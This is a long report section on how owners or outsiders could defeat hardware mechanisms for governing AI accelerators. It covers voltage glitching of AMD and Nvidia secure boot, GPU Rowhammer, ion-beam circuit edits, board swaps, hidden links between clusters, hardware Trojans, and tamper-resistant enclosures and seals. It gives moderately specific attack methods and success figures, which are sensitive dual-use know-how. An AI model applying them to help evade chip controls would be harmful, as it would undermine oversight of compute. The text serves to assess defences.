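In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked the security processor in AMD's Epyc server chips, which holds the attestation key and manages the encryption of protected virtual machines. The processor's read-only code loads an AMD public key from a flash memory chip on the circuit board, compares the key's hash (a short digest) with a stored value, and then uses the key to check firmware loaded later.

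The team put its own public key in the flash memory, along with firmware signed to match. Normally the key comparison would fail and the processor would stop. The team lowered the voltage during the comparison by sending false commands to the regulator that supplies the security processor. They timed this by monitoring traffic to the flash memory, which also showed whether the attempt had worked, since the processor loads more firmware only if it has accepted the key. After each failure, a small controller reset the machine and tried again, making about 1,100 attempts an hour.

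The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc then on sale. Once the team had tuned the timing, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded. The average time to a successful attempt ranged from 13.5 minutes on the oldest generation (Zen 1) to 46.5 minutes on the newest (Zen 3). The equipment cost about $42 and was small enough to fit inside a server. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours.

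The team could now run its own code on the security processor, and it extracted the secrets behind the chips' attestation keys. As proof, it signed the title of its paper with the keys, and anyone can verify the signatures with the public keys that AMD's servers supply for the chips. Buhren and Krachenfels explain how an attacker could buy an Epyc processor, extract its key at home and use forged reports to access a virtual machine in a data centre they had never entered. They describe this remote attack as a consequence of their results, but demonstrated only the key extraction and, on a Zen 2 system, altered firmware that ignored a customer's ban on decrypting protected memory.

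AMD's version-specific keys, mentioned earlier, were meant to limit the damage from theft. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret s₂₅₅ and applies a one-way function H repeatedly, so that firmware with version number *v* receives

s_v = H^(255 − v)(s₂₅₅)

Firmware with version number 7 can apply H once more to get the secret for version 6, but it can't reverse H to get the secret for version 8. An attacker who exploits a flaw in old firmware therefore gets only the keys for that version and earlier ones. The team bypassed this protection by labelling its own firmware version 255. The read-only code then applied H zero times and returned the start of the chain, from which the team derived valid keys for every possible firmware version of its Zen 3 chip.

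### Nvidia's Tegra X2

Bittner and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. They targeted a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing, which was easier to attack than the signature check. The loader runs any code that has a correct checksum, without checking for a signature. On chips that Nvidia sells, fuses disable this loader. The start-up code reads the fuses and jumps past the loader, so a fault that disrupts the jump lets the loader run.

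Timing was the main difficulty, because the chip gives no outward signal just before it reads the fuses. Searching the whole start-up period would have taken about 8.5 days per pass. The team found a signal that always comes after the fuse check, which narrowed the search to about eight minutes per pass. The first success came after roughly eight hours. Once the team knew when to inject the fault, it could open the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. It then read out the protected start-up code and the keys that decrypt the next stage of firmware.

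The team gives no total price but describes the equipment as cheap and readily available. The eight hours do not include the work of understanding the chip, which leaked source code for a related Nvidia chip greatly helped. Nvidia reproduced the attack and said that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

These figures do not transfer directly to an H100. The Epyc processors are server chips of the kind that work alongside accelerators, but the newest one tested dates from 2021, and the Tegra X2 came out in 2016. An accelerator's complicated power supply may make it harder to find the right place to disturb, though Bittner and colleagues note that such complexity also makes a chip harder to protect. Cheap voltage glitches have defeated secure boot on complex chips from both AMD and Nvidia, but doing the same to a current accelerator could cost much more.

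### Once per chip or at every restart

An injected fault has only a temporary effect. The altered firmware still has the wrong signature, so the chip will reject it at the next restart unless the attacker repeats the fault. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's goal.

An attacker needs only one successful fault to steal a device key. As with a memory interposer, the attacker can then remove the equipment. If they also restore the original firmware, an inspector might find only some traces of soldering. Such key theft is the main danger for location checks and attestation, and the danger is greater if a key from one chip is useful beyond that chip.

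Offline licensing has no secret to steal, so the owner has to keep altered firmware running. This requires repeating the fault at every restart and leaving the equipment inside the server, where an inspector could find it. Bittner and colleagues consider this practical on the Tegra X2, where the fault would add only a few seconds to the start-up. Sellers of modification kits have already built permanent glitching hardware for the Nintendo Switch games console.

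Suppose someone simultaneously attacks 10,000 accelerators in a cluster, each as vulnerable as AMD's Zen 3 processor, and successes arrive independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 46.5 minutes per chip, the attack would take about 46.5 × (ln 10,000 + 0.58) minutes, or 7.6 hours, to succeed on every chip. With an average of ten seconds per chip, it would take less than two minutes. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that their successes were unevenly spread over time, so real waits could be longer. At $42 per chip, the equipment would cost $420,000, a small sum for anyone who can afford such a cluster, but somebody would also have to open and rewire every server.

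A chip running altered firmware can also produce reports that show nothing wrong. Buhren and Krachenfels found that replacing the security processor's firmware does not change a virtual machine's measurement, so the virtual machine still passes attestation.

### What the defences cost

The RP2350, a small processor for embedded devices that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, had several defences against faults. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* (January 2025), four entries succeeded, three of them by fault injection. Hextree, a security team that the company had hired separately, found another fault attack. The announcement gives no success rates or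 equipment prices, but one winner, Marius Muench, described months of work with many dead ends.

Glitch detectors monitor the supply voltage and stop the chip if it changes abnormally. They need little silicon, but a very sensitive detector may stop a healthy chip, which would be expensive in a training run that uses thousands of accelerators. Hextree found that the RP2350's detectors caught many glitches at their highest setting but missed enough that an attack was still feasible. The detectors also miss very local disturbances. Another winner, Kévin Courdesses, ground away part of the package and fired a laser at the back of the silicon. This made the chip compute the hash for its signature check from different data. When that data was a genuine signed program, the check passed and the chip ran his unsigned program. Nvidia has patented a detector in which circuits on one power supply monitor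 the voltage of another. Buhren and Krachenfels think this is promising, but expect that some glitches might still escape it.

Repeating a check forces the attacker to cause several faults. At 1,100 attempts an hour, a fault that succeeds 0.2% of the time takes an average of 27 minutes to achieve. Two independent faults with the same odds would take about nine and a half days, and three 13 years. Programmers can also represent "valid" by a long pattern of bits, so flipping one bit cannot turn a refusal into an acceptance. These measures add some running time, which hardly matters at start-up but may matter for a check that runs during training.

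But the faults may not be independent. An attacker who has learned to disturb one instruction knows much of what is needed to disturb the next, and Hextree managed a double fault on the RP2350 with reasonable reliability. An engineer may also leave a step unprotected. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that accepts a reboot command but assumed that the function that carries out the reboot would receive safe input. Muench needed to skip only one instruction there to run his own code.

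Random delays slow start-up slightly, but they make the attacker guess when the check will happen. If the check can happen at any of 100 moments, an attacker who can't see the delay needs about 100 times as many attempts. However, Hextree found that side-channel measurements could reveal the RP2350's delays, which would let an attacker time the fault to the check.

With redundant logic, two circuits do the same work and the chip stops if they disagree. This roughly doubles the silicon for the duplicated part, which is practical for a small security engine but not for a whole accelerator. Parts that both copies share remain exposed. Aedan Cullen, another winner, attacked the memory that stores the RP2350's security settings. The chip checked for power faults by reading a known word alongside the settings. Cullen cut the memory's power just after one of these reads. The memory then kept returning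 the known word in place of the real settings, and that word happened to switch debugging on.

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults, and how much laser attacks cost. Customers could block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by changing settings, but blocking Cullen's and Courdesses's required a new version of the chip, so chips already sold remain vulnerable to those two.

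Buhren and Krachenfels also suggest limiting what an attacker can steal through a successful fault. The chip could derive its attestation key from a hash of the firmware instead of a version number, so that altered firmware would receive a key that no verifier recognises. The drawbacks are that even a harmless update would change the key, and that a chip could no longer produce keys for older firmware, as it can in AMD's design. This defence would protect attestation but wouldn't stop altered firmware from ignoring a licence.

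For licensing, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding random timing to the thousands of security blocks described earlier, so that one lucky glitch achieves very little. By contrast, Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure.

### Memory faults that software can trigger

An attacker can cause some faults without physical access to the hardware. Ordinary working memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory keeps refreshing it. Opening a row to read or write it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A program that repeatedly opens the same rows fast enough can drain a neighbouring cell before its next refresh and flip the bit. This attack, known as Rowhammer, has worked on ordinary computers for more than a decade.

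Lin, Qu and Saileshwar first caused such flips in the memory of a separate Nvidia GPU, the A6000 workstation card, in *GPUHammer* (2025). They showed that the flips could make an AI model less accurate. In *GPUBreach* (2026), the same researchers and several colleagues flipped bits in the tables that determine which memory each program may use to gain control of the whole computer.

Nvidia recommended error-correcting code, or ECC, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards, ECC can correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows the card by up to 10%. ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they produced too few bit flips to put two in the same block.

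In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame this protection on the A6000. Across four workstation models, they produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as *GPUHammer*, sometimes two or three in one block. Three flips in a block can escape detection. Two make the GPU stop, but only after about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the attackers' program to use the corrupted tables and take control of the host. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

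Published code makes a Rowhammer attack much easier to spread than a voltage glitch. A glitch requires someone to wire up every machine, while a Rowhammer program can run on any vulnerable card an attacker can reach over a network. The attacker still has to find the weak bits on each card.

The cards found vulnerable so far are workstation models. *GPUThor* caused no bit flips on the L4 or L40, two data-centre cards, or on the A30, which has the same general type of stacked memory as the H100. *GPUHammer* caused none on the A100, the H100's predecessor. Lin and colleagues say these cards may be immune, or may have defences that a more sophisticated pattern could beat. Their published list of tested cards does not include the H100 or B200.

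Even a successful attack on an H100's memory would give the chip's owner less than it would give a hacker, because the owner already controls the host. It would help the owner defeat a governance mechanism that kept a usage counter or a licence's expiry date in the GPU's main memory, but it would not reveal a device key in the fuses or change a decision made by the read-only start-up code. A designer could therefore remove much of the risk by keeping the mechanism's data inside the processor.

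## Implants, edited circuits and swapped parts

Hardware changes persist after a chip restarts, unlike injected faults. After delivery, an owner can edit the silicon, move chips to other boards or add a connection that the regulator doesn't know about. Someone with access to the design files, the factory or the shipment can tamper before then, and may alter far more chips in one operation.

### Editing a finished chip

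The focused ion beam used to expose wires for probing can also cut wires and lay new ones. Chip makers use it to test a correction before they pay for new masks, the patterned plates from which a factory prints each layer. An attacker could cut the wire that carries the result of a licence check and connect the receiving end to a supply line, so that the circuits relying on the check always receive the signal for "valid". A similar cut could stop a usage counter.

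*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey, reports that ion-beam machines are precise to about 2.5 nanometres and ranks ion-beam attacks as the most expensive form of fault injection. Such invasive methods have worked on simpler chips, but the survey found little public evidence of success against phone processors. AI accelerators are at least as complex, so they are probably just as hard to attack this way.

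Some security chips have an active shield, a mesh of wires over the top layers that carries a constantly changing pattern. If somebody cuts a wire, the pattern is disrupted and the chip reacts. According to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), an attacker with an advanced ion beam can add wiring that carries the pattern around the cut, or edit the circuit that checks the pattern. The shield also takes up a lot of space and protects only the front of the chip.

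Circuit editing mainly threatens licensing and metering, which depend on circuits that check licenses or count usage. An attacker trying to defeat location checks or attestation would do better to read the device key.

Each edit changes only one chip, so even with chips from the same wafer, the operator has to open each one, find the same spot and cut again. If one edit took a working day, editing 100,000 chips would occupy 400 machines for a year, not counting the chips ruined in the process. Petrie's scattered security blocks would multiply the work, since the attacker would have to disable thousands of them on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that ion beams are getting cheaper, but a lower price does not remove this labour.

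The cut and the new metal stay in the silicon permanently, but to find them an inspector would have to open the package and know where to look. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips hinders attackers but also makes alterations harder for defenders to find.

### Moving chips to other boards

Replacing parts takes soldering equipment and practice, and a workshop can do it on thousands of boards. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Those cards had no governance mechanism to defeat, but moving an accelerator off a board that holds a meter or tracker would take much the same skills.

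A board swap therefore defeats any function that sits beside the chip rather than inside it. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting guarantee processors to existing accelerators, for instance by replacing the network controller, because this would be much quicker than waiting for new chips. They accept that an attacker could separate such a part from the accelerator more easily than circuitry on the same silicon. The owner might put an ordinary network controller back.

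Each swap affects one board, although a production line lowers the cost of repeating it. A swap leaves solder marks and serial numbers that don't match the maker's records. A regulator who relies on remote reports would notice only that a device had stopped reporting, which also happens when a device breaks.

O'Gara and colleagues propose component pairing as a defence. The parts of an accelerator compare identifiers and will not run in an unrecognised combination. Serial numbers would not be enough, because an attacker could program a replacement part to repeat the old number. Each part must instead prove that it holds its own secret key. The attacker must then extract a key from one of the parts or make the accelerator skip the comparison, perhaps with a voltage glitch.

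Pairing also complicates repairs. Parts fail regularly in large clusters, so somebody must be able to authorise a new pair, and an attacker can try to steal or forge that authorisation. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken chips securely as an open research question.

### Hidden links between clusters

Some proposals limit how many AI chips can exchange data quickly, because frontier training depends on fast connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a pod of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's text but not gradients, the numerical corrections that training produces. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring.

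A hidden link defeats the limit because separate pods can share a training run while exchanging very little except gradients. Each of *n* pods holds a full copy of the model's weights *w* and works on its own share of the data. Pod *i* computes a gradient g_i, the pods average their gradients, and each applies the same update

w ← w − η · (g_1 + … + g_n) / n

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. All the copies stay identical, as if one large cluster had done the work.

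For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of gradients takes up 200 gigabytes. A limit of one megabyte per second would allow more than 150,000 words of text a second, but one exchange of gradients would take 2.3 days, and a large training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the speed of connections between AI servers at around 100 gigabytes per second, which is fast enough to complete the exchange in two seconds.

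The owner can get this speed without tampering with every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges, passing averaged gradients between pods. With one bridge in each pod of 128 chips, an owner could join 100,000 chips by compromising 782 of them, less than 1%. If tampering is possible but expensive, limits on cluster size are therefore much cheaper to defeat than a mechanism that the attacker must break on every chip.

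A hidden link also undermines metering, because the owner can report one large run as many small ones. Location checks and licences on individual chips still work.

A link between pods may require a cable that inspectors could find. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras, physical barriers and inspections during construction, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks for hidden rooms and pipes. But an owner might not need a new cable, because O'Gara and colleagues describe a slower method that sends the data through the host processor over its existing connections. Pods may also need less bandwidth to work together as methods for training across distant sites improve, so a bandwidth limit that works today could become too high.

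Baker and colleagues consider a cluster that mixes compliant chips with malicious ones that keep no record of what they exchange. They propose that each compliant chip require a signed certificate from every chip it connects to, and then either encrypt the connection or periodically repeat the challenge. This should stop an ordinary unregistered chip, but a malicious device with a stolen device key might still pass.

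### Backdoors in the design and the masks

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip's circuits. Most research on Trojans concerns changes made before the chip exists. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues date public discussion of the threat to a 2005 warning from the US Department of Defense, and give kill switches and information leaks as typical purposes. A Trojan in an accelerator's security engine could defeat all four governance functions, because it could accept any licence, undercount operations or reveal the device key on a secret command.

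A change to a chip's design file passes into every mask made from that file, and every chip printed from an altered mask has the alteration. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One successful change to the H100's design file before production could have reached all of them, with no extra work per chip. However, the attacker gets one main chance and may have to prepare years before the chips go into use.

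The change can be very small. Designers build logic from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made circuits such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, or a buffer, which passes the bit on unchanged. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026) searched four libraries for cells that do different jobs but look alike under an electron microscope, comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers. Five pairs of cells in the newest library, for a 28-nanometre process, had identical via patterns. The most similar pairs were mainly opposites, like the inverter and the buffer, so an attacker could swap one for the other and reverse a signal without moving a wire.

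Dorschel and colleagues then altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, by swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. The swaps made the circuit that decides whether a program may use privileged functions always grant access, which would let ordinary software bypass secure boot and read protected keys. They did not manufacture the altered processors. The backdoor would become obvious as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need many more cells.

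The number of people such an attack would require is less clear. Dorschel and colleagues think one person with access to the files could do it, either an employee of the foundry (the company that manufactures the chip) or an outsider who intercepts the files on their way there. But somebody with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's masks leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval. Both accounts can be true, because those approvals apply to changes made after the foundry has accepted a design, and an intruder who alters the files before then may get the altered version approved.

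Designers can pack a chip's layout tightly to leave less room for added circuits. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against a team of three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts left the attackers some openings.

Testing the finished chip is unlikely to reveal a Trojan with a rare trigger. Power measurements can reveal an unexpected circuit, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that the smallest Trojans they can detect are 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a Trojan with fewer than about eight million could go unnoticed.

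### Tampering during assembly and shipping

After the silicon leaves the foundry, other companies package it with memory, mount it on a board and ship the server. Someone at any of these stages can swap a part or add a device across a batch or shipment. As with board swaps after delivery, the effect on governance depends on the part, but here the owner may not know about the change.

Diverting parts may be simpler than altering them. Petrie and Aarne point out that if workers fit the guarantee processor in a later step, someone can remove some of the accelerators first. Those chips would have no mechanism to defeat and no sign of tampering, and the only evidence would be a gap between the number of chips made and the number of finished devices. Putting the guarantee processor on the same mask as the accelerator would prevent this, but the new designs would take several years. Otherwise somebody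 has to count the chips from the foundry onwards. Scher and Thiergart favour this kind of supply-chain tracking over searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips.

### Implants aimed at the owner

The owner has reason to worry about implants too, because a foreign government could want a chip that sends back information about its user or fails at a chosen time. *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection* (2009) proposes an attack in which a saboteur alters a manufacturing step so that transistors wear out early, which would look much like ordinary ageing. The paper does not report a real case.

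On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20, a less advanced accelerator the company sells in China, could be tracked, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). According to Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. The lawmakers' calls are on record, but neither those calls nor the experts' alleged remarks show that the H20 contains a backdoor.

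Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain any of these. It argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. It contrasts hardwired controls with optional software that the customer runs knowingly. The single-point-of-failure argument is a strong objection to remote shutdown, but it is weaker against a location check that cannot disable anything.

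Outsiders could not verify the denial because they cannot inspect the H20's full design. By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the chip, especially for government work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Reports of physical trackers followed within days. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries a Reuters story in which two people with direct knowledge said that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. Two of them described a 2024 case in which Dell servers had large trackers on their boxes and smaller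 ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Another person said they had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers.

The story relies on anonymous sources, but there are several and their accounts agree. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers, and the supply-chain sources did not know who had installed them or where. Dell said it did not know of any such government programme, and Nvidia said it did not put secret tracking devices in its products. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, thought it as likely as not that the companies hadn't known about the tracking.

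None of these accounts describes a tracker inside a chip, so they do not support the allegation about the H20. The devices were more like the trackers that US investigators have long hidden in shipments of aircraft parts. They show where a shipment goes only until somebody finds them, and the resellers evidently knew where in the shipments to look for them.

### Open designs and shared oversight

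A regulator and an owner who distrust each other could both benefit from an open design. Petrie and Aarne want anyone to be able to audit the guarantee processor for backdoors that would let a government spy and for flaws that would let insiders evade the rules. Open designs also attract more testing. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does "90%" of its test attacks on open-source systems because they are easier to study.

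Chip makers are unlikely to publish the design of a whole accelerator, so Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the governance functions in separate blocks that the maker can open to auditors. But Baker and colleagues warn that an open security block could be a decoy, so auditors must confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it. They must also check that the design has no backdoor and that the manufactured chip matches the design. The backdoor check matters most when a country designs its own chips and has to satisfy a rival.

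Several parties could oversee production together, with representatives who compare the file that arrives at the foundry with the one they approved, then follow the masks and wafers through the factory. Baker and colleagues consider oversight of manufacturing one of the more ambitious options. It would expose valuable trade secrets and could not help with chips already sold. If one side instead picked a foundry it trusted, as the US Department of Defense does through its Trusted Foundry Program, the other side would have the same doubts that China had about the H20. Even a secure factory would not protect against someone who stole the firmware signing keys, since that person could change the chips' behaviour without altering the silicon.

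### Cutting up a sample

Inspectors can check finished chips against a design by taking a few apart, which destroys them. Technicians grind and etch away the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design file.

Puschner and colleagues tested a faster version that images only the lowest layer, from the back. One team planted ten mismatches between each of four chips and its design file, and another team searched 3.4 million cells and found 37 of the 40. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the software also raised 360 false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues later found all 40 with an improved method, but no method that relies on vias can tell apart cells with identical via patterns.

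Designers can avoid that problem by leaving out the lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28-nanometre design, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. The researchers expect more lookalikes in newer processes, though they tested only one library, for a 28-nanometre process less advanced than the H100's. An attacker could also change the impurities that give a transistor its electrical properties without changing its shape. Special imaging can in principle reveal this, but it costs much more.

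Chip size is another obstacle. Imaging less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres and has finer features. Baker and colleagues propose using many microscopes or electron beams at once, imaging each layer on a different copy of the chip, or scanning only the security module. The last option would require by far the least imaging, but it would miss a change elsewhere that bypasses the module.

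Destructive imaging works best against a backdoor in the masks, because every chip made from those masks has it and one thorough examination could be enough. It is a poor way to find edits made after delivery. If an owner has altered ten chips out of 100,000, inspectors who cut up a few at random will almost certainly pick untouched ones. Inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves, since a dishonest manufacturer could supply clean chips.

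## Enclosures, seals and chips that disable themselves

Probing, glitching, memory interposers and circuit edits all require bringing tools close to the electronics. A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around a chip, board or rack that reveals or reacts to attempts to open it. Banks have used such enclosures for decades to protect the cryptographic keys that secure customers' PINs, and nobody has publicly broken into the best of them. But a bank's device is a plug-in card that runs fairly cool and serves one computer, whereas an AI accelerator gives off far more heat, exchanges data with thousands of others and sometimes needs repair.

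### Meshes and radio waves

The simplest protection is a switch under the lid. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), describes early bank devices in which opening the lid erased the keys by cutting power to the memory that held them. Maintenance engineers could get around this by disabling the sensors on one visit and extracting the keys on the next. Makers then set the electronics in hard resin, but a patient attacker could scrape it away and reach a chip with a probe.

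High-end devices therefore surround the electronics with a mesh of fine conducting tracks. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys. The tracks have to be close together, because a thin drill could otherwise pass between them. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) reports that the tracks on the most sensitive layer of the mesh in IBM's devices were at most 0.3 millimetres apart.

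The mesh needs a battery because its circuit has to work from the day the device leaves the factory, including while the device sits unplugged in a warehouse. Below about −20 °C, a memory chip can retain its contents for several seconds without power, so an attacker could freeze the device, cut through the mesh and read the keys. To prevent this, makers add a sensor that erases the keys if the device gets too cold. But an aircraft's hold can reach −40 °C, which can trigger the sensor during shipping, and Anderson recalls buying devices on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Suppliers typically ship them in insulated boxes with gel packs. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) adds that a sensor that must run on very little power cannot measure very sensitively.

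*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) points out that IBM's elaborate manufacturing process is difficult to extend to a whole server case, and uses radio waves instead. A transmitter inside the metal case sends out a signal, and a receiver records how it arrives after reflecting off everything inside. Inserting an object changes the reflections and raises an alarm. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres wide pushed 16 millimetres into the case. The paper reports reliable detection in a running server only for needles 1 millimetre wide pushed in 40 millimetres. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes, and a plastic or glass tool might disturb the signal less.

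Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) point out that moving fans can also change the reflections when nobody is tampering. A less sensitive alarm would be triggered less often by the fans but would miss more intrusions. Anderson describes this trade-off for tamper alarms in general. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also warn that a determined attacker might copy the environment to learn how the sensor responds. The owner of an AI cluster would have thousands of nearly identical servers to practise on.

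### Keys that depend on the enclosure

An enclosure can work without a battery if the device never stores its key. The enclosure serves as a physically unclonable function (PUF), an object whose tiny manufacturing differences give it a fingerprint that nobody can deliberately copy. Each time the device starts, it measures this fingerprint and calculates the key from it. If somebody damages the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change and the device can no longer calculate the key.

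Immler and colleagues built such a cover, 14 centimetres square, from ordinary flexible circuit board. It contains two sets of 16 electrodes, and a circuit underneath compares their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage). This gives 128 values that differ randomly from one cover to the next. In the team's security tests, the software assigned each value to one of 40 intervals, and the sequence of intervals determined the key.

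Heat, humidity and age also shift these values slightly, so the device has to correct small errors. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, give typical targets of less than one failure in a million attempts to recover the key, or even one in a billion. But error correction that is too strong would also correct the changes caused by drilling, a problem that *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a "dilemma".

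The damage can be expressed as the number of guesses an attacker needs to recover the key. If an attack changes *d* of the values, and each contains *b* bits that the attacker can't predict, the attacker has to try up to about

2^(d × b)

combinations. Immler and colleagues estimated *b* at 3.46. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide changed at least 23 values, which makes about 80 bits, or 10^24 combinations. That is too many for almost any attacker. When they drilled a 5-millimetre hole and reconnected the cut electrodes with thin wire, 18 values had still changed, which makes 62 bits. After a repair to a 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight had changed. This leaves about 28 bits, or roughly 200 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can search.

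The researchers made the attack easier by using the cover's actual values to choose the position of the smaller hole, and by repairing part of the mesh around the larger one from the inside before fitting the cover. A second type of measurement would still have detected both repairs. The researchers also didn't know how anyone could use such a small hole to attack the electronics. Even so, the tests show that an attacker who cuts the mesh can sometimes recover the key by repairing the mesh.

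A larger or finer mesh would help. Maringer and Hiller calculated that, in one practical scenario, an attacker would face 2^128 combinations only if the mesh provided at least 459 measured values of three bits each. Immler and colleagues' cover has 128 values, but the two studies made different assumptions.

A device with a PUF still needs continuous sensing whenever it is on. Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key may take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key also passes through wires and registers each time the device calculates it, so an attacker who got past the enclosure could try to read it there.

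### IBM's processors and the FIPS 140 standard

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, with four levels of security. IBM's 4758, a leading product of the early 2000s, was the first commercial device to reach Level 4. Anderson describes a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4, and says experts could often attack Level 3 devices easily.

The 4758's mesh consisted of four overlapping zigzag patterns in a plastic sheet. IBM set the sheet in a chemically similar resin, so an attacker cutting inwards would struggle to find the tracks. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 trying to attack the device, but he writes that they "never figured out how to attack the hardware".

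The attack that worked on the 4758 exploited its software. Most customers ran an IBM banking application on the device, and Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found flaws in the application's commands. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that together made the device leak PINs or keys. The enclosure stayed intact, so there was no tampering for it to detect. A guarantee processor could have the same weakness, because it would have to accept licences, updates and requests through a computer that the owner controls.

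Few products have reached Level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. NIST, the US standards agency, certified one IBM model, the 4770, in August 2023, with the certificate set to expire on 21 September 2026 (*Certificate #4558*, 2023). The certificates for three older IBM models have already expired (*Certificate #3164*, *Certificate #3410*, *Certificate #4079*). Expiry does not mean that anyone has broken the devices, and these certificates belong to an older version of the standard. Utimaco (2026), a large maker of security hardware, announced in May that its general-purpose device had reached Level 3 under the current version.

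Even a Level 4 certificate is weak evidence of how hard an enclosure is to open. Immler and colleagues examined an HP module with a single loop of tracks one millimetre wide, far coarser than IBM's mesh. The module had both Level 3 and Level 4 certificates, and the only apparent difference between the two versions was that the Level 4 one erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

The lack of a public break is also weak evidence about state attackers, who have little reason to publish. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a battery-powered chip while it was still live. It was protected by wires set in epoxy, an older and weaker design than the 4758's. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost of each additional device. An owner who wants to free a whole cluster might have to pay that thousands of times.

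### Seals

A seal is much cheaper than a mesh because it only has to show an inspector that somebody has opened what it seals. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and note that data centres usually have cameras already.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 types of seal in the 1990s and 2000s and found ways to open them and hide the evidence, usually within minutes and with simple tools. Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but argue that it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being detected.

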